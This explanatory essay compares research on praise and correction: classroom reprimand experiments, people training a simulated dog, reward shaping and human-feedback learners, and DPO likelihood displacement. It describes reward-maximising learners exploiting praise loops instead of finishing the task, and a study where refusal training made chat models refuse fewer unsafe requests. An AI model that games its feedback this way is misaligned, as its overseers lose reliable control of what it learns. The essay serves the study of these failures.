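The children were on task only half the time in the praise-only phase, when the ratio of praise to reprimands was about 20:1, but three quarters of the time in the first phase, when the ratio was zero. Two phases were meant to have no reprimands. Aggression became more frequent in those phases, and the teacher gave a few reprimands when it was necessary to stop dangerous behaviour, such as shooting rubber bands or twisting arms.

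During the praise-only phase, on-task behaviour rose for two days and then fell sharply. Acker and O'Leary suggest that the children at first took the praise as a sign that the teacher was watching again and might reprimand them, then learned that she would not.

The experiment had only one teacher, nine children and short phases. Praise may have had little room to help in the early phases, when the children were already on task most of the time. The praise-only phase also came right after three days in which the teacher had ignored everything, so she was trying to restore order with praise. Acker and O'Leary add that praise may matter over a longer period, for example for the children's interest in the work or their relationship with the teacher. These limitations don't explain the drop from 76% to 50%, which shows that the reprimands, or the teacher's reactions more generally, had been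 keeping the children at work. The later rise from 51% to 80%, with praise held at the same level, suggests that the reprimands were responsible.

In *The efficacy of an all-positive approach to classroom management*, Pfiffner, Rosén and O'Leary (1985) tested whether a teacher could manage eight second- and third-graders with behaviour problems using rewards alone. The children were on task most when the teacher combined ordinary rewards, such as praise and displaying good work, with reprimands and loss of privileges. They were on task least when she kept the ordinary rewards but dropped the reprimands and loss of privileges. With stronger rewards, such as extra recess activities and time for songs or drawing, they did almost as well as under the combination. Pfiffner and colleagues concluded that a teacher can manage a class with rewards alone, but that this may take a lot of time, powerful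 individual rewards, and first establishing good behaviour with both rewards and punishments.

*The efficacy of all-positive management* (Pfiffner and O'Leary, 1987) tested the last of these conditions with eight other children, who had no history of negative consequences in the class. This time even the stronger rewards were not enough to keep the children on task and their work accurate. Adding negative consequences improved both at once. The teacher could then withdraw the negative consequences without losing the gains, as long as she withdrew them gradually.

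These results are compatible with the line that Caldarella and colleagues found. The condition that worked best in the 1985 experiment had a ratio of about 3.5:1, well within the range of the classes Caldarella and colleagues studied. None of their elementary classes averaged more than 0.87 on the praise scale, so the last part of the line, where there are no reprimands, is an extrapolation. The middle schools reached 0.98, but the teachers with the highest ratios there were presumably using CW-FIT, which provides points and prizes as well as praise. Pfiffner and colleagues had found that strong rewards could largely replace reprimands.

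All the children in the O'Leary experiments had behavioural or academic difficulties, so other children might have kept working without reprimands. But children with such difficulties might be expected to be the most likely to find a reprimand rewarding. Their on-task behaviour fell when the reprimands stopped, whereas it should have risen if the reprimands had been reinforcing misbehaviour.

### Corrections that teach a new skill

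The children in these classrooms mostly knew how to sit and work, but the case is different when learners don't yet know what to do. In *Assessing the efficacy of and preference for positive and corrective feedback*, Simonian and Brand (2022) gave each participant three unfamiliar tasks. Participants were told what they had done correctly on one task and how to fix their mistakes on another, and received no feedback on the third. They mastered only the task with corrective feedback. When they could then choose between the two kinds of feedback, all of them chose correction more often.

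Godinez, Brand and colleagues (2024) ran an extended version in *A Further Investigation Regarding the Efficacy of and Preference for Positive and Corrective Feedback*. Nine of the ten participants mastered the task with corrective feedback, and the tenth mastered the one without feedback. The preference for correction was weaker this time. Of the eight participants who had a choice, four preferred correction and the other four had mixed preferences.

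Corrections probably have the advantage because they give the learner more information. Suppose a step in a new task can be done in four ways, one of them right, and the learner guesses. Praise identifies the right way only if the first guess is correct, which happens one time in four. A correction such as "use the third one" identifies it in the other three cases. "That's wrong", without the answer, still leaves three possibilities. So these experiments favour corrections that show what to do instead, and provide little evidence about disapproval alone. They also involved few people and compared kinds of feedback without testing any mixture, so they give no best ratio for teaching a skill.

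They do show that a high ratio of praise to correction is a poor general rule. Useful feedback for a beginner who makes many mistakes will contain many corrections. As the learner improves, there will be fewer mistakes to correct, so the ratio will rise. Someone who saw only the ratios and scores could easily conclude that praise had produced the skill.

### When the reprimand comes late

The teacher in Acker and O'Leary's experiment reprimanded pupils immediately. A teacher who is busy with another pupil may be two minutes late. If a boy calls out at 10:00 and returns to his arithmetic before he is reprimanded at 10:02, the reprimand comes right after arithmetic. If children are on task 75% of the time, as in the first phase of that experiment, about three in four reprimands that come long after the offence will reach a child who is working.

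The effect of a late reprimand, given once the child is working, depends on how he feels about reprimands. If he dislikes them, working has just had an unpleasant consequence, but if he wants the teacher's attention, working has just been rewarded and calling out has gone unrewarded for two minutes. In both cases the reprimand has less effect on calling out than the teacher intended.

*Increasing the suppressive effect of delayed punishers*, a review of laboratory and applied research, describes this weakening as a gradient in which a punishment may suppress the behaviour less the longer it is delayed. It also sets out ways to make late punishments more effective. Language is an obvious way to connect a late punishment to the act. A teacher can tell a child "You called out two minutes ago", but a trainer can't explain this to a dog.

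Some researchers have treated promptness as part of the strength of a reprimand. Abramowitz and colleagues (1992), in *ADHD children's responses to stimulant medication and two intensities of a behavioral intervention*, compared medication with immediate and delayed reprimands in boys with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The two "intensities" in the title were immediate and delayed reprimands.

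However, a punishment can still work after a delay. Slocum, Vollmer and Donaldson (2019), in *Effects of delayed time-out on problem behavior of preschool children*, studied four children who hit others, broke things or ignored rules. Problem behaviour decreased in every child who received delayed time-out, and in three of the four it stayed low even with a delay of 90 to 120 seconds. Time-out lasts longer than a remark and is harder to miss, which may be why it still worked. Four children are too few to show how often delayed time-out works.

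### Why criticism seems to work

People who give corrections usually judge them by what happens next, which can mislead them even when the correction is immediate. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described flight instructors who had concluded that praise harms pilots and criticism helps them. The instructors had noticed that the next landing was usually worse after they praised an exceptionally smooth one and usually better after they harshly criticised a rough one.

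The instructors could have seen the same pattern if they had said nothing. A landing depends partly on skill and partly on luck, such as a gust of wind. A very rough landing probably involved bad luck that is unlikely to be as bad next time, so the next landing tends to be closer to the pilot's average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

A die shows how strong the effect can be. If an instructor criticises the die whenever it shows a one and praises it whenever it shows a six, the next roll will be higher five times out of six after criticism and lower five times out of six after praise. The average next roll is 3.5 in both cases, because the remarks don't influence the die.

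Regression to the mean can even hide the harm a correction does. Suppose criticism upset the pilots and lowered their next score by one point. Pilots who had scored one would then average 2.5 on the next attempt. The instructor would still see them improve by 1.5 points after the criticism, although they would have improved by 2.5 if the instructor had said nothing.

Teachers are in the same position if they reprimand a class when it is at its noisiest. The noise would probably have fallen anyway, but the reprimand appears to have worked. If they praise the class at its quietest, the next few minutes will probably be louder, and praise appears to make things worse. A teacher who learns from these experiences will reprimand more and praise less. The criticism trap leads to the same habit, but there the children really do sit down when told, whereas regression to the mean can produce the habit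 even if they don't react at all.

A noisy class may quiet down without a reprimand, so to find out whether one helped, a teacher would have to compare the minutes after it with the minutes after equally noisy moments when she kept quiet. The classroom experiments largely avoid this problem by comparing whole phases, since the teacher's instructions for a phase don't depend on how noisy the class was a moment ago. But when a user complains only about an assistant's worst answers, the next answer will often be better even if the complaint had no effect, because the assistant chooses its words with some randomness.

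## People training a virtual dog with rewards and punishments

The classroom studies could seldom isolate the effect of a reprimand, because children react to a teacher for many reasons, such as wanting attention or trying to amuse classmates. A simulated dog has neither motive. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) used a game about training such a dog to find out how people expect a learner to interpret praise and scolding.

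### The Garden-Path task

The dog walks on a grid of nine tiles, one tile at a time. It starts at the bottom left and should go up twice, then right twice into the house, without stepping in the garden.

| Path | Path | House |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Garden | Garden |
| Start | Garden | Garden |

In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 different dogs take a single step. Together the trials covered every possible step on the grid. After each step the participant moved a slider that ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to a few treats (+1). The instructions said that points equally far from the middle were equally good or bad for the dog.

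The researchers then added up the feedback along a route that leaves the path and comes back: up, up, right, down, down, left. If a participant praises every correct step and scolds every wrong one, the three steps along the path and the step out of the garden earn 4 × 0.5 = 2 points. The step into the garden and the step within it lose 2 × 0.5 = 1 point, so the dog returns to its starting point with a net gain of 1 point. In the experiment, the average gain was 1.20, and 36 of the 39 participants gave feedback that produced a net gain for the lap.

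This is a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that returns to its start with a net gain in reward even though some of the actions are punished. In the example, a dog that goes straight to the house earns 2 points, and one that walks the loop five times first earns 7. A learner that tries to maximize its points will therefore keep walking into the garden, although its owner scolds it every time.

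The scolding makes the garden less attractive to the dog, since a lap would earn 2 points without it, but the praise on the way back more than makes up for the scolding. A learner that gets approval for repairing its own errors can likewise gain reward by making them.

### How strong the punishment would have to be

If each praise adds r and each scolding subtracts p, the total reward for the lap is 4r − 2p. This is no longer positive once a scolding is at least twice as strong as a praise. With praise at 0.5, that requires a shock for each of the two garden steps.

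However, the dog can still gain reward from a smaller loop. From the top middle tile, it can step down into the garden, left onto the path, up, and right again. One step is punished and three are praised, so each lap gives a net reward of 3r − p, where r is the praise and p is the punishment. To remove the gain, the punishment would have to be at least three times as strong as the praise. With praise at 0.5, that would be 1.5 points, but the slider only allows a punishment of 1, so the owner would also have to lower the praise to at most a third of a point.

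The dog on the smaller loop gets three praises for every scolding, a ratio consistent with much of the advice given to teachers. A dog that goes straight home under the same owner gets no scoldings. So we can't tell from the ratio of praises to scoldings whether misbehaviour is rewarded overall. To find out, we have to add up the feedback along each route that returns to its starting point.

Participants seem to have understood what the dog would gain. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) reanalysed this experiment and added several more in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. They report that 35 of the 39 participants thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to getting nothing, and 22 thought it would prefer one shock followed by three praises to getting nothing. Most participants therefore believed the smaller loop would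 still be attractive even with the strongest punishment.

### How far ahead the learner looks

On the loop, the scolding comes first and most of the praise comes later. Whether the trip is worthwhile depends on how much the learner cares about later feedback. Reinforcement-learning programs express this as a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which they multiply a reward once for every step they have to wait for it. The value of an action is then

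value of action = feedback now + γ × value of the best action available next.

A dog on the top middle tile is one step from the house, so finishing earns one praise, worth 0.50. With γ = 0.90, the six steps of the larger loop are worth −0.50, −0.45, +0.41, +0.36, +0.33 and +0.30, or 0.44 in total. Each further lap is worth 0.53 times the one before, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so looping forever is worth 0.44 / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.95. The table gives the same calculation for other discount factors and for the smaller loop.

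| Discount factor γ | Finish at once | Larger loop forever | Smaller loop forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.26 | 0.35 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 2.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 2.64 | 4.61 |

The larger loop earns the dog more than finishing when γ is above about 0.87, and the smaller loop does when γ is above about 0.74. If the dog got treats worth 1 point at the door, finishing would be better than the larger loop when γ is 0.90, but still worse than the smaller one. A short-sighted dog does what its owner wants because the scolding is immediate and it gives little weight to the praise that follows, while a dog that plans further ahead goes back into the garden because it gives that praise more weight.

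These loops need several steps, with later feedback counting towards earlier actions. A person can't create one by rating a single answer from a chat assistant when no further steps follow, but a developer could by training the assistant to maximise total approval over a whole conversation.

### Training one dog over several days

Real owners see the same dog again and can change how they treat it. In the second experiment of 2015, 37 people each trained one dog over eight game days. The dog followed a script: it improved over five days, performed perfectly on the next two, and walked the larger loop on the last. Participants thought their feedback was working, and none rated the dog as completely unresponsive.

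On the last day, feedback from 24 of the 37 participants still gave the dog a net reward for the loop, with an average gain of 0.67 points, less than in the first experiment. Participants had given less praise for correct steps as the dog improved, which suggests that some were trying to wean it off rewards.

The 2019 paper tested whether people would give feedback that removed the loop's net reward. Another 41 people saw the dog perform perfectly for seven days before it walked the loop. This time the average net reward was 0.19 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.55, so the loop may no longer have been rewarding overall. Ho and colleagues point out that other loops could still have given a net reward, and a rough calculation supports them. Correct steps along the path still received about 0.43 points each that day. If the step out of the garden received the same, the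 two garden steps must have carried a penalty of about 0.77 each. The smaller loop would then give a net reward of 3 × 0.43 − 0.77, or about half a point.

Even so, this result limits what the first experiment can show. People who judged isolated steps by 24 unfamiliar dogs produced large gains on the loop, while people who had watched one dog succeed for a week nearly eliminated those gains.

### Payment or information

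Ho and colleagues explain the loops by distinguishing two ways to use feedback. A teacher can use it as a reward that the learner tries to accumulate, or as information about whether the last action was correct. A learner of the second kind, which the 2019 paper calls action-signalling, treats praise and scolding as evidence of which step the teacher wants on each tile, rather than as points to add up.

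In the version that Ho and colleagues programmed, feedback of size f multiplies the odds that a step is correct by e^(2f). Praise of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a scolding of the same size divides them by 2.7. From the top middle tile the dog can go left, right or down. If it has no prior expectations, it gives each step a one-in-three probability of being correct. A single scolding for going down lowers that step's probability to 16%, and three scoldings lower it to 2%. Praise elsewhere on the loop doesn't raise it again because that praise concerns other steps, so the feedback that misleads the first kind of learner teaches this kind correctly.

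People may use shocks and treats as incentives but scolding and praise as messages, and the slider may have mixed the two. To test this, Ho and colleagues gave 40 people a scale with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a scale with only verbal feedback. At least one loop gave the dog a net reward for 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second, so the kind of feedback made no detectable difference.

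The loops show that people don't design feedback for a learner that maximises total reward over many steps, but they are weaker evidence that people mean feedback as information. Someone could intend praise as a reward and not notice the loop, and the 2019 paper acknowledges that even people who understand reinforcement learning often make this mistake. People may also picture a dog that wants praise but doesn't plan ahead. With γ = 0, the value of an action is just the feedback it gets, so the same feedback suits both kinds of learner. Ho and colleagues respond with the question about two scoldings and four praises, which showed that participants expected the dog to care about later praise. But a dog could care about later praise without being able to plan a detour through the garden to get it.

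Not everyone gave feedback that an action-signalling learner would interpret correctly, either. In the 2019 analysis, 15 of the 39 participants roughly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that took the dog away from the house. With this feedback, a dog can walk back and forth on the path and keep collecting rewards without ever being punished. Most of these participants had mentioned the house when asked to describe the goal, so misunderstanding the task can't fully explain their feedback. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first.

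Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) give a more general reason for treating feedback as information in *Social is special*. In one of their examples, a mentor praises a student, Allen, for writing short, clear sentences. The praise stops after graduation, but Allen keeps writing this way because he has come to like it. If he had done it only for the praise, we would expect him to return to his old style.

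### What happened when the learners really learned

Three further experiments in the 2019 paper, with 180 people each, replaced the scripted dog with programs that learned from each participant's feedback. Four of the six programs maximised reward. Two of these learned by trial and error, and the other two planned with a map of the grid. Within each pair, one started out more optimistic about untried steps. The remaining two programs were action-signalling learners. Training lasted ten game days of at most ten steps each. In the third experiment, the learner was portrayed as a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

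People taught the action-signalling learners the whole task but largely failed with the others. The reward-maximising learners learned to stay on the path, but then walked around on it collecting praise and often never went into the house.

In simulations for the first of these experiments, all six programs learned the task from a teacher who rewarded only entering the house and punished garden steps and backward steps. Participants, however, kept praising steps along the way to the house. They praised these steps no less when teaching reward-maximising learners than when teaching the others, and in the first experiment they gave the planning programs slightly more of this praise than the trial-and-error ones. The planning programs, which were better at finding rewards, were harder to teach.

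This changes what we can conclude about corrections from the garden loop. In the calculations, a punished act becomes worth repeating, but in the experiments with real learners, walking in the garden became rare, as the participants wanted, so their punishments worked. Praise for steps that should only have been a means to an end caused most of the problems.

Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, varied the discount factor directly. Their dog moved along a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. It always started next to the door, so to teach it to head for the door from every tile, people first had to lure it away. The analysis covered 749 people, who could train up to three dogs each.

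| Learner | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, γ = 0 | about 49% |
| Reward-maximising, γ = 0.1 | about 47% |
| Reward-maximising, γ = 0.45 | about 36% |
| Reward-maximising, γ = 0.9 | about 23% |
| Action-signalling (two versions) | 26–33% |

An ideal teacher who can see the dog's internal state needs 11 steps on average, whatever the discount factor. The decline from 49% to 23% therefore reflects how people teach, and it fits the idea that they expect a short-sighted learner.

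The low scores of the action-signalling learners are more surprising given the earlier results, but the design of the task probably explains them. A teacher who honestly praises every step towards the door will seldom see the dog on the far tiles, so she has to reward steps in the wrong direction and later reverse that feedback. The action-signalling learners added up or averaged all the feedback for a step, so early praise for going left kept counting. The reward-maximising learners gave most weight to the latest feedback and could change direction quickly. Treating feedback as information helps when the teacher's signals are honest, but old signals interfere with learning when she has to mislead the learner for a while.

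### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Programmers ran into these loops before psychologists studied them. A learner may take very long to reach the final goal by chance, so programmers often add small rewards for progress, which they call reward shaping. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a program that should ride a bicycle to a distant point. If it also earns a reward for keeping its balance, it may learn to ride in circles. A robot footballer that earns points for getting the ball may likewise learn to prioritise touching it over scoring.

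Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The programmer first gives every state of the world a number, its potential, written Φ. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1, the extra reward is the change in potential. A loop ends at the potential where it began, so the extra rewards around it add up to zero. When γ is below 1, the intermediate states' potentials still cancel, so two routes of equal length between the same points earn the same extra reward.

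For the dog, let the potential rise by 0.5 with each correct step along the path, from 0 at the start to 1.5 on the top middle tile. Give the garden tile in the centre a potential of 0 and the one below it −0.5. With γ = 1, the larger loop then looks like this:

| Step | Praise and scolding | Change in potential | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | +0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Up | +0.5 | 0.5 to 1.0 | +0.5 |
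| Right | +0.5 | 1.0 to 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Down into the garden | −0.5 | 1.5 to 0 | −1.5 |
| Down within the garden | −0.5 | 0 to −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Left, back to the start | +0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | +0.5 |
| Whole lap | +1.0 | | 0 |

Only the feedback for stepping into the garden differs from what a typical participant would have given. The dog now loses 1.5 points for that step, three times what it gains from one praise. This cancels the points it could earn again after returning to the path, so it gains nothing by repeating the smaller loop either. A separate reward for entering the house gives the dog a reason to finish.

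Ng and his co-authors proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping of this kind never changes which behaviour is best. They also proved that, unless the programmer knows more about the task, any other extra reward, apart from rescaling the existing rewards, can make a worse behaviour earn the most reward.

This remedy works well for a programmer who writes the rewards, but poorly for people who give feedback by hand. The right size of a punishment depends on how far along the path the dog was when it went wrong, which a person can't easily work out while watching. In the 2019 experiments, people didn't move towards such a scheme even when the learner was exploiting their praise.

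### Learners that fit the way people give feedback

Another remedy is to change the learner rather than people's habits. TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, treats feedback as a judgement of the act. The program learns to predict the feedback a person would give for each possible act, then chooses the act with the best predicted feedback. On the top middle tile, it predicts praise for going right and a scolding for going down, so it goes right. It doesn't count praise it might get three steps later, so that praise can't lead it to choose an act that it predicts will be scolded.

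The drawback is that the program doesn't plan. A learner that has reaching the house as its goal can work out a new route if the old one is blocked, whereas one that considers only the next judgement needs feedback on the new steps too. The 2019 paper makes a similar objection to short-sighted learners in general. TAMER also wouldn't help much with people who praise every step on the path, because it would predict praise for walking in either direction.

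*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) introduced COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which instead starts from the observation that the numbers people give as feedback depend on how the learner currently behaves. An owner may warmly praise a clumsy dog for a step she would hardly notice in a well-trained one. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, describes the evidence for this. Researchers set learners' behaviour in advance to be good, average or bad, then compared the feedback people gave while watching them.

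COACH therefore treats feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the learner usually does in that situation. Its basic update is the policy-gradient rule with the person's feedback in place of the reward.

Suppose going right from the top middle tile is worth 1 and going down is worth 0. A dog that goes right half the time averages 0.5, so the advantage is +0.5 for going right and −0.5 for going down. Once it goes right 90% of the time, it averages 0.9, and the advantages are +0.1 and −0.9. A teacher who gave feedback this way would start with praise and punishment of equal strength and end with punishment nine times as strong as praise. She would go well past the 3:1 ratio needed to close the smaller loop in the garden just by reacting less to what she had come to expect.

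The people who trained one dog over many days praised it less as it improved, as they would if they were comparing each step with its usual behaviour. But they still gave about 0.43 points for correct steps after a week of perfect performance, when the advantage of those steps over its usual behaviour would have been zero. Real feedback seems to lie somewhere between a fixed judgement of the act and a comparison with the learner's usual behaviour.

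*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* reports that COACH reaches a local optimum with feedback that depends on the learner's behaviour. A local optimum is a policy that no small change would improve, though a very different one might be better. In a case study, a trainer used COACH to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the method to a learner that learns only from raw Minecraft images and a person's feedback.

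How well COACH works also depends on what people mean by their feedback. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined three kinds of feedback: marking whether an act fits the desired policy, giving an ordinary reward, and expressing an advantage. They found that COACH can end up with poor behaviour under these kinds of feedback, including the advantage feedback it was meant for. Their variant, episodic COACH, provably converges for all three. A new user won't know which kind of feedback a program is designed for, so the program has to learn from whichever kind they give.

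## Preference pairs that set a corrected answer against the original

A user who corrects an assistant often shows what the answer should have been, whereas a person training a virtual dog can only rate how good a step was. The correction gives the developer a preference pair that contains both the error and its replacement. But the two responses are usually very similar, and DPO can then make both less likely.

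The corrected answer and the original are similar because people change no more than they have to. For example, a user changes "October 7" to "7 October" in a list of meetings and leaves the rest alone. DPO compares the log-probabilities of the two texts, and each log-probability is a sum with one term per token. If both lists begin with "Budget review", the terms for those words are identical and cancel. At the date, training raises the probability of "7" and lowers that of "October", as the user would want. After the date, both lists continue with the same words, such as "at 14:00 in room 3". Training raises the probability of these words after "7 October" and lowers it after "October 7". Because the model predicts them from nearly the same internal state, the two effects largely cancel, and what remains can make the words less likely in both lists.

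Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, measured this kind of conflict in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several language models answered each prompt and GPT-4 picked the better answer. In 71.4% of the test pairs, a training step that made the rejected answer less likely would by itself have made the preferred answer less likely too. The two answers in each pair were written separately. Pairs in which one answer is an edit of the other would presumably conflict more often.

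### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Earlier papers attributed likelihood displacement to long responses, the number of training examples, or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues showed that it also happens with a single prompt and one-token answers. Their prompts were statements for the model to agree or disagree with. They first trained each model briefly to imitate the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair. The table compares the start of each run with the point at which the preferred answer had lost the most probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

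| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another spelling of No; Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of No; Yes, Yeah |
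| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of Sure; Maybe, No, Never |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, was benign because Llama-3-8B still output "yes", using tokens that differed only in a capital letter or a leading space. The catastrophic cases occurred when the preferred and rejected answers had similar meanings. For example, models trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to output "Yes".

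The results were similar when the researchers skipped the initial imitation training or replaced DPO with IPO (identity preference optimization), a related method that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses.

### Why the opposite answer gains

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token in its vocabulary has a list of the same length, the token's unembedding. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get the token's score. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total to get the token's probability.

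In a constructed example, each list is a single number, the word's position, which is 1 for No, 2 for Never and −1 for Yes. A word's score is its position times the hidden value, plus a constant for that word, chosen so that the starting probabilities are 0.80 for No, 0.15 for Never and 0.05 for Yes. Raising the hidden value by one would add 1 to No's score but 2 to Never's, reducing No's lead over Never, so training has to lower the hidden value to increase that lead. Lowering it by a step s multiplies each probability by e^(−position × s), before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one.

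For a step of 1, No becomes 0.80 × e⁻¹ = 0.294, Never becomes 0.15 × e⁻² = 0.020 and Yes becomes 0.05 × e¹ = 0.136. Dividing each by their total, 0.451, gives the second row of the table. The loss is the DPO loss with β = 1 and the starting model as the reference.

| | No | Never | Yes | No divided by Never | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 5.3 | 0.69 |
| Hidden value down by 1 | 0.653 | 0.045 | 0.302 | 14.5 | 0.31 |
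| Hidden value down by 2 | 0.225 | 0.006 | 0.769 | 39.4 | 0.13 |
| Separate scores, same lead as for 1 | 0.903 | 0.062 | 0.034 | 14.5 | 0.31 |
| Separate scores, same lead as for 2 | 0.954 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 39.4 | 0.13 |

The probability of Yes rises from 0.05 to 0.30 and then to 0.77, while No's lead over Never keeps growing and the loss keeps falling. No and Never are on the same side of zero, so the model can only move away from Never by also moving away from No and toward Yes. The damage isn't visible at first, because No gains slightly, reaching 0.803, until the hidden value has fallen by about 0.14. Up to that point, Never loses more probability than Yes gains.

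The example holds the word positions fixed. Real training moves them too, which directly pushes No up and Never down and so weakens the effect. In the last two rows, each answer has its own independent score, so this direct push is the only one. DPO then raises the score of No, lowers the score of Never by the same amount and leaves the score of Yes unchanged. As the score of No rises, its log-probability grows at a rate of 1 − (probability of No − probability of Never), which is always positive, so No can't lose probability.

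A single pair of one-word answers can therefore cause displacement only in a model with shared parameters. But a model without them could apply a correction only to the exact answer a user had corrected.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for models in which training changes both the hidden embeddings and the unembeddings. The other tokens that gain most are those whose unembeddings align with the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. If the two unembeddings are similar, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred answer's meaning.

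### Training to refuse that produced fewer refusals

One-word answers are artificial, so Razin and colleagues also trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request in the SORRY-Bench safety benchmark, they sampled two answers from the model being trained. A separate model judged whether each answer was a refusal. If only one was, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them. They trained with DPO on 85% of the data and kept the rest for testing.

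After training, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on the test requests. The share of unsafe training requests that Llama failed to refuse rose from 25.6% to 66.6%, or 2.6 times the original rate. The training therefore reinforced the behaviour it was meant to reduce, without anything like a pupil's wish for attention being involved.

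The models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both sampled answers were refusals. In those pairs, training pushed down one refusal relative to another, just as it pushed down Never relative to No. When Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals, the refusal rate dropped in both cases. Choosing the better of two similar answers at random instead of with the reward model made little difference.

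These data were meant only to increase refusals. They did not reward helpfulness at all, so any loss of safety would not be the kind a developer might expect from training a model to be more helpful.

### A score for pairs that are too similar

If similar pairs cause the damage, a developer could remove them before training. This requires measuring similarity as the model represents it, since No and Never share few letters. Razin and colleagues derived a measure from their theory, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

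CHES = A · B − A · A.

A is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and B is the same sum for the rejected response. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A higher score predicts more displacement.

Suppose the preferred response has A = (2, 1), so A · A is 5. A rejected response with B = (−1, 2) has A · B = 0 and a score of −5, so the pair should be safe. One with B = (3, 2) has A · B = 8 and a score of 3, which predicts trouble. The score depends on length as well as likeness, since two identical responses get 0 and a rejected response whose B points the same way as A but is longer gets more. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the products between hidden embeddings were positive on UltraFeedback, so extra tokens in the rejected response usually raised the score. Corrections that shorten an answer, such as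 cutting "YES, water is wet" to "YES", would therefore tend to score high.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained a separate copy of each model on each group. Without exception, the higher the group's score, the more probability the preferred responses lost. In the groups with low scores, they gained probability. Results on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, were similar.

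Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. The most similar pairs by this measure also mostly gained probability. This seems to contradict the worry about user edits, but the result may not apply to data in which almost every pair is an edit. The answers in UltraFeedback came from different models, so even its closest pairs may include few real edits.

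In the refusal experiment, the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and DPO then increased refusals instead of reducing them. Keeping up to 15% worked as well, but above that the refusal rate fell again. They also found no displacement with human-labelled answers from a varied set of models, even without filtering.

### Pushing down an answer that is already unlikely

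A rejected answer that the model would hardly ever give can also cause probability to move to the wrong place. When training pushes down a very unlikely response, most other responses can lose probability as well, while the most likely one gains it. Ren and Sutherland (2024) called this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

A simple example has four possible answers, each with its own score. A push of size 1 against the rejected answer lowers its score by one minus its probability and raises every other answer's score by that answer's own probability. The most likely of the other answers therefore rises most. The table compares a case where the rejected answer is unlikely with one where it is likely. Answers A, B and C have the same relative probabilities in both cases.

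| | A | B | C | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely rejected answer, before | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After the push | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Likely rejected answer, before | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| After the push | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

When the rejected answer is unlikely, another answer, B, loses about as much probability as the rejected one, even though nobody criticised B. If B is the corrected answer, the correction has made it less likely. When the rejected answer is likely, it has enough probability to lose that the other answers lose none.

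Separate scores prevented displacement in the example with No and Never, but here B and C lose probability despite them. The difference arises because DPO also pushes the preferred answer up. For one-word answers, the side effects of the upward and downward pushes on all other scores cancel exactly. In longer answers, the two pushes act after different preceding words, so their side effects needn't cancel.

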